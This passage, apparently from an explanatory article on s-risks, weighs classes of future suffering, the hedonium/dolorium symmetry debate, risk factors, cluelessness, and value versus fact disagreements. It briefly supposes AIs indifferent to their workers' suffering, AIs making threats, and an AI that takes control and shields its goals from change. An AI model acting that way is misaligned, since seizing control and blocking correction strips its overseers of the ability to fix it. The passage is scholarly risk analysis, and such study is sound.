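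This favours agential risks over incidental ones, because a worker that suffers as a side effect spends most of its energy on work. It favours them even more over natural risks, because starving animals use very little of a star's energy. Within the agential class, it favours sign errors, some forms of sadism, and threats by agents that try to do the most harm with the fewest resources. It gives less weight to a tyrant who keeps a fixed number of prisoners in ordinary cells, because he intends their suffering but doesn't optimise it.

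Daniel and Christiano partly agree here. Both discount evil intent and take conflict seriously, but only Daniel also takes accident seriously.

Christiano's conclusion is too strong. We don't know how much suffering a designer could produce per joule, and if the multiplier were only 10, the incidental outcome above would contribute 100 times more than the designed one. An indifferent AI might also devote a far larger share of its resources to its workers than a threatener would devote to victims. A class with less expected suffering can still deserve more effort if it is much easier to prevent. This might be true of incidental suffering, for example if workers could be designed not to feel pain.

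### Whether happiness is as cheap as suffering

The extreme ratios between s-risks and extinction depend on the assumption that very bad futures can be much worse than very good futures are good. Shulman (2012) challenged this assumption in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* According to the reference entry *Hedonium*, the essay introduced the word "hedonium" for resources arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and "dolorium" for resources arranged to produce as much pain as possible. Shulman expected, by symmetry, that a joule would produce as much pleasure in hedonium as pain in dolorium.

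In animals, the worst pains appear to be more intense than the best pleasures. Evolution may explain this imbalance, since an animal can lose all its future offspring through one injury but rarely gains as much from one meal or mating. A designer of digital minds would not have to copy it. Christiano put the chance that good experiences can be as efficient as bad ones above 25%.

If the symmetry holds, even weak benevolence could be enough for happiness to outweigh suffering in a future. A civilisation might devote 0.1% of its resources to optimised happiness while threateners devote 0.001% to optimised suffering. If happiness and suffering took equal resources to produce, there would be 100 times as much happiness as suffering. If suffering took only a thousandth of the resources that happiness did, there would be ten times as much suffering as happiness.

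However, a weak preference for happiness may not secure even 0.1%. An AI could prefer a happy galaxy to an empty one but prefer a galaxy full of paperclip factories to both, so it would build factories everywhere. Its benevolence would create happiness only if it were willing to give up some factories. Even then, the happiness would not reduce the suffering, so the outcome could still be an s-risk.

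Knutsson (2017) doubts that the symmetry claim has a clear meaning. Nobody could say whether a joule can produce more fear or more pride without knowing what counts as one unit of each, and Knutsson sees the same problem with pleasure and pain. One proposal is to count just noticeable differences, the smallest changes in feeling that a subject can detect. But a machine built to have as many of these as possible might not seem to suffer especially badly.

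Even if the units made sense, pleasure and pain could differ in other ways despite equal output per joule. Hardware that produces pain might be easier to invent. Equal output also doesn't imply that the best pleasure is as intense as the worst pain, because hardware that produces the largest total of either might spread it over many mild experiences. A reply on the website of the Center for Reducing Suffering questions whether any pleasure could match the worst pain in intensity. If people are mainly motivated by the wish to relieve needs and desires, there may be no pleasure beyond perfect contentment, and so no positive counterpart to agony.

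Christiano argued that evolution explains both why animals want to go on living and why they hate pain so intensely. Suffering-focused writers often discount the wish to live because evolution would have given it to animals however much they suffered. Anyone who does so needs a reason not to discount the hatred of pain on the same grounds.

The symmetry claim makes it possible to say what values would justify a ratio above 1,000. Let *h* be the happiness that a future would otherwise contain and *k* the exchange rate between suffering and happiness. Extinction loses *h*. An s-risk that replaces the happiness with an amount of suffering *D* loses *h* + *kD*, so it is

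*R* = 1 + *kD*/*h*

times as bad. In the table, 1 stands for what all available resources could produce if someone devoted them to optimised happiness or to optimised suffering.

| Happiness lost (*h*) | Suffering added (*D*) | Exchange rate needed for *R* > 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 999 |
| 0.01 | 1 | About 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 9,990 |

For a classical utilitarian, whose *k* is 1, even the worst possible future is only twice as bad as losing the best possible one. But someone who expects an ordinary future to realise a hundredth of its potential needs an exchange rate of only 10 if the s-risk uses all available resources. If it uses a thousandth of them, the necessary rate is far higher. On views where happy lives that never begin are no loss, *h* drops out and the threshold no longer applies, though the deaths of people alive at the time would still count.

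### Scenarios nobody has described

These comparisons leave out unknown s-risks, which Baumann suspects may outweigh the known ones. If known scenarios accounted for a tenth of expected suffering, halving the risk of every one of them would reduce the total by only 5%. The ranking of the classes is also uncertain, because no one knows how the unknown risks divide among them.

Althaus and Gloor argue that the same ignorance also counts against extreme optimism. They report that some prominent effective altruists privately estimated the ratio of future happiness to suffering at 1,000,000 to 1, counting extreme happiness and extreme suffering as equally weighty. Slight doubt greatly lowers such an estimate. If someone is 99% confident in a model that implies that ratio and gives a 1% chance to happiness and suffering being equal, the ratio of expected happiness to expected suffering falls to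 about 200 to 1, assuming the total amount of experience is the same in both cases.

This argument moves estimates closer to an even balance but does not imply that the expected future is bad. Althaus and Gloor think the expected ratio of happiness to suffering is above one, plausibly well above. They are less confident about the median future, because most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely futures with enormous amounts of it.

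### Risk factors

If s-risks have many possible sources, including unknown ones, blocking them one at a time won't achieve much. In 2019 Baumann therefore turned to conditions that would make s-risks in general more likely or more severe. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks* describes four such factors. It borrows the idea from disaster prevention, where bad government makes the damage from an earthquake worse without causing the earthquake.

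- Advanced technology, above all the ability to settle space, raises the amount of suffering that is possible.
- A lack of effort to prevent s-risks could result from ignorance, competition or indifference.
- Weak security and law enforcement would leave people and AIs free to harm others.
- Polarised values would make compromise harder and conflict more dangerous.

Baumann guesses that a world with all four factors would be more than four times as bad as a world with one, because a society that works well in some respects can make up for failures in others. Even if few people cared about suffering, for instance, a government that took every group's concerns into account might adopt cheap measures to prevent it. Enforcing a basic rule against deliberate harm could prevent the worst outcomes in a polarised world. If each factor tripled the risk and the effects multiplied, all four would raise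 it 81-fold.

Knutsson singles out the ability to create vast numbers of new beings as a basic risk factor, since a fixed population limits how many can suffer. Knutsson also suggests that some philosophical ideas may be risk factors, such as approval of revenge or the belief that adding happy lives is worth an increase in extreme suffering. Being a risk factor wouldn't make such an idea harmful overall or justify suppressing it.

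Greater concern for suffering should reduce incidental and natural risks, but Baumann notes that it might increase agential ones, because threateners can exploit compassion. Christiano suggested that almost all s-risks exist because some civilisations hate suffering. This follows fairly directly from the view that only conflict is likely to lead to optimised suffering. Even so, Christiano guessed that mature civilisations of this kind reduce s-risks on balance, since they would add little incentive for threats and would use their influence against suffering.

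Risk factors can show that a measure would help in many scenarios, but they don't give the likelihood of any class. Choosing them also requires some speculation about scenarios. For example, Baumann suspects that strong defences may be more dangerous than strong weapons, because nobody could stop a ruler who tortured minds within his own territory. That judgment depends on a particular picture of a divided, spacefaring civilisation.

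### Effects too distant to predict

The expected suffering in a class matters for practical decisions only if people can predictably change it. DiGiovanni discusses the objection that they can't, which philosophers call cluelessness. The probability of s-risks may depend on many things people today cannot know, and later events could cancel or reverse whatever they achieve. If each century has a 10% chance of wiping out the effect of a reform, the reform has about a 35% chance of still having an effect after 1,000 years and a 0.003% chance after 10,000.

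An effect that reverses is worse than one that fades. A measure with a 51% chance of reducing suffering by some amount and a 49% chance of increasing it by the same amount has only 2% of the expected benefit of a measure certain to achieve that reduction. If those probabilities are slightly wrong, the measure could increase suffering in expectation.

DiGiovanni's main reply concerns persistent states, which last for a very long time once the world enters them. An AI that takes control and protects its goals from change could create one. Someone trying to make a better persistent state more likely only has to predict events until the world enters it. The reform in the example would then need to survive decades instead of millennia. But it may still be very hard to tell which state will lead to less suffering, and two states that look different at first could gradually converge.

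The other reply is to help later generations, who will know more, prevent s-risks themselves. DiGiovanni suggests promoting norms against actions that risk immense suffering. This requires less foresight about particular scenarios, but it depends on the norms lasting and on people who hold them still having power.

Each reply suits some classes better than others. The first suits incidental and agential risks from AI, because goals that permit or seek suffering could become permanent when the first very powerful AIs appear. Helping animals on other planets is a decision for a civilisation that can reach them. People today can affect that decision mostly through the values they pass on, so the second reply applies there.

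### Which disagreements are about values

DiGiovanni divides the case for prioritising s-risks into three premises, and most of them mix values with facts.

| Premise | Part that depends on values | Part that depends on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Focus on the long-term future | Future beings matter morally | People can predictably help them |
| Give priority to intense suffering | How much weight suffering deserves | How easily people can reduce it compared with achieving other goods |
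| Aim to prevent the worst outcomes | | A few influenceable factors cause much of the expected suffering, and the worst futures are far worse than typical ones |

The last premise is in tension with the argument from many routes. If suffering is spread over countless unrelated scenarios, no small set of causes accounts for much of it. The two are compatible only if the scenarios share causes, such as indifference or conflict, as the work on risk factors assumes.

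Whether to prioritize s-risks over extinction risks depends heavily on values. People who agree on every fact can still reach opposite conclusions if they differ on how much happiness it takes to outweigh a given amount of suffering.

The ranking of the classes depends much more on facts than on values. Two people who both want to minimise total suffering might still disagree about whether to work on making digital workers painless or on preventing threats between AIs. To settle this, they would need to know how much likelier the workers' suffering is, how much more suffering a threatener could cause with the same energy, and which of the two risks people can prevent. Values affect this ranking mainly for those who count only suffering above some threshold of intensity. They would disregard any number of digital workers whose suffering stayed below it.
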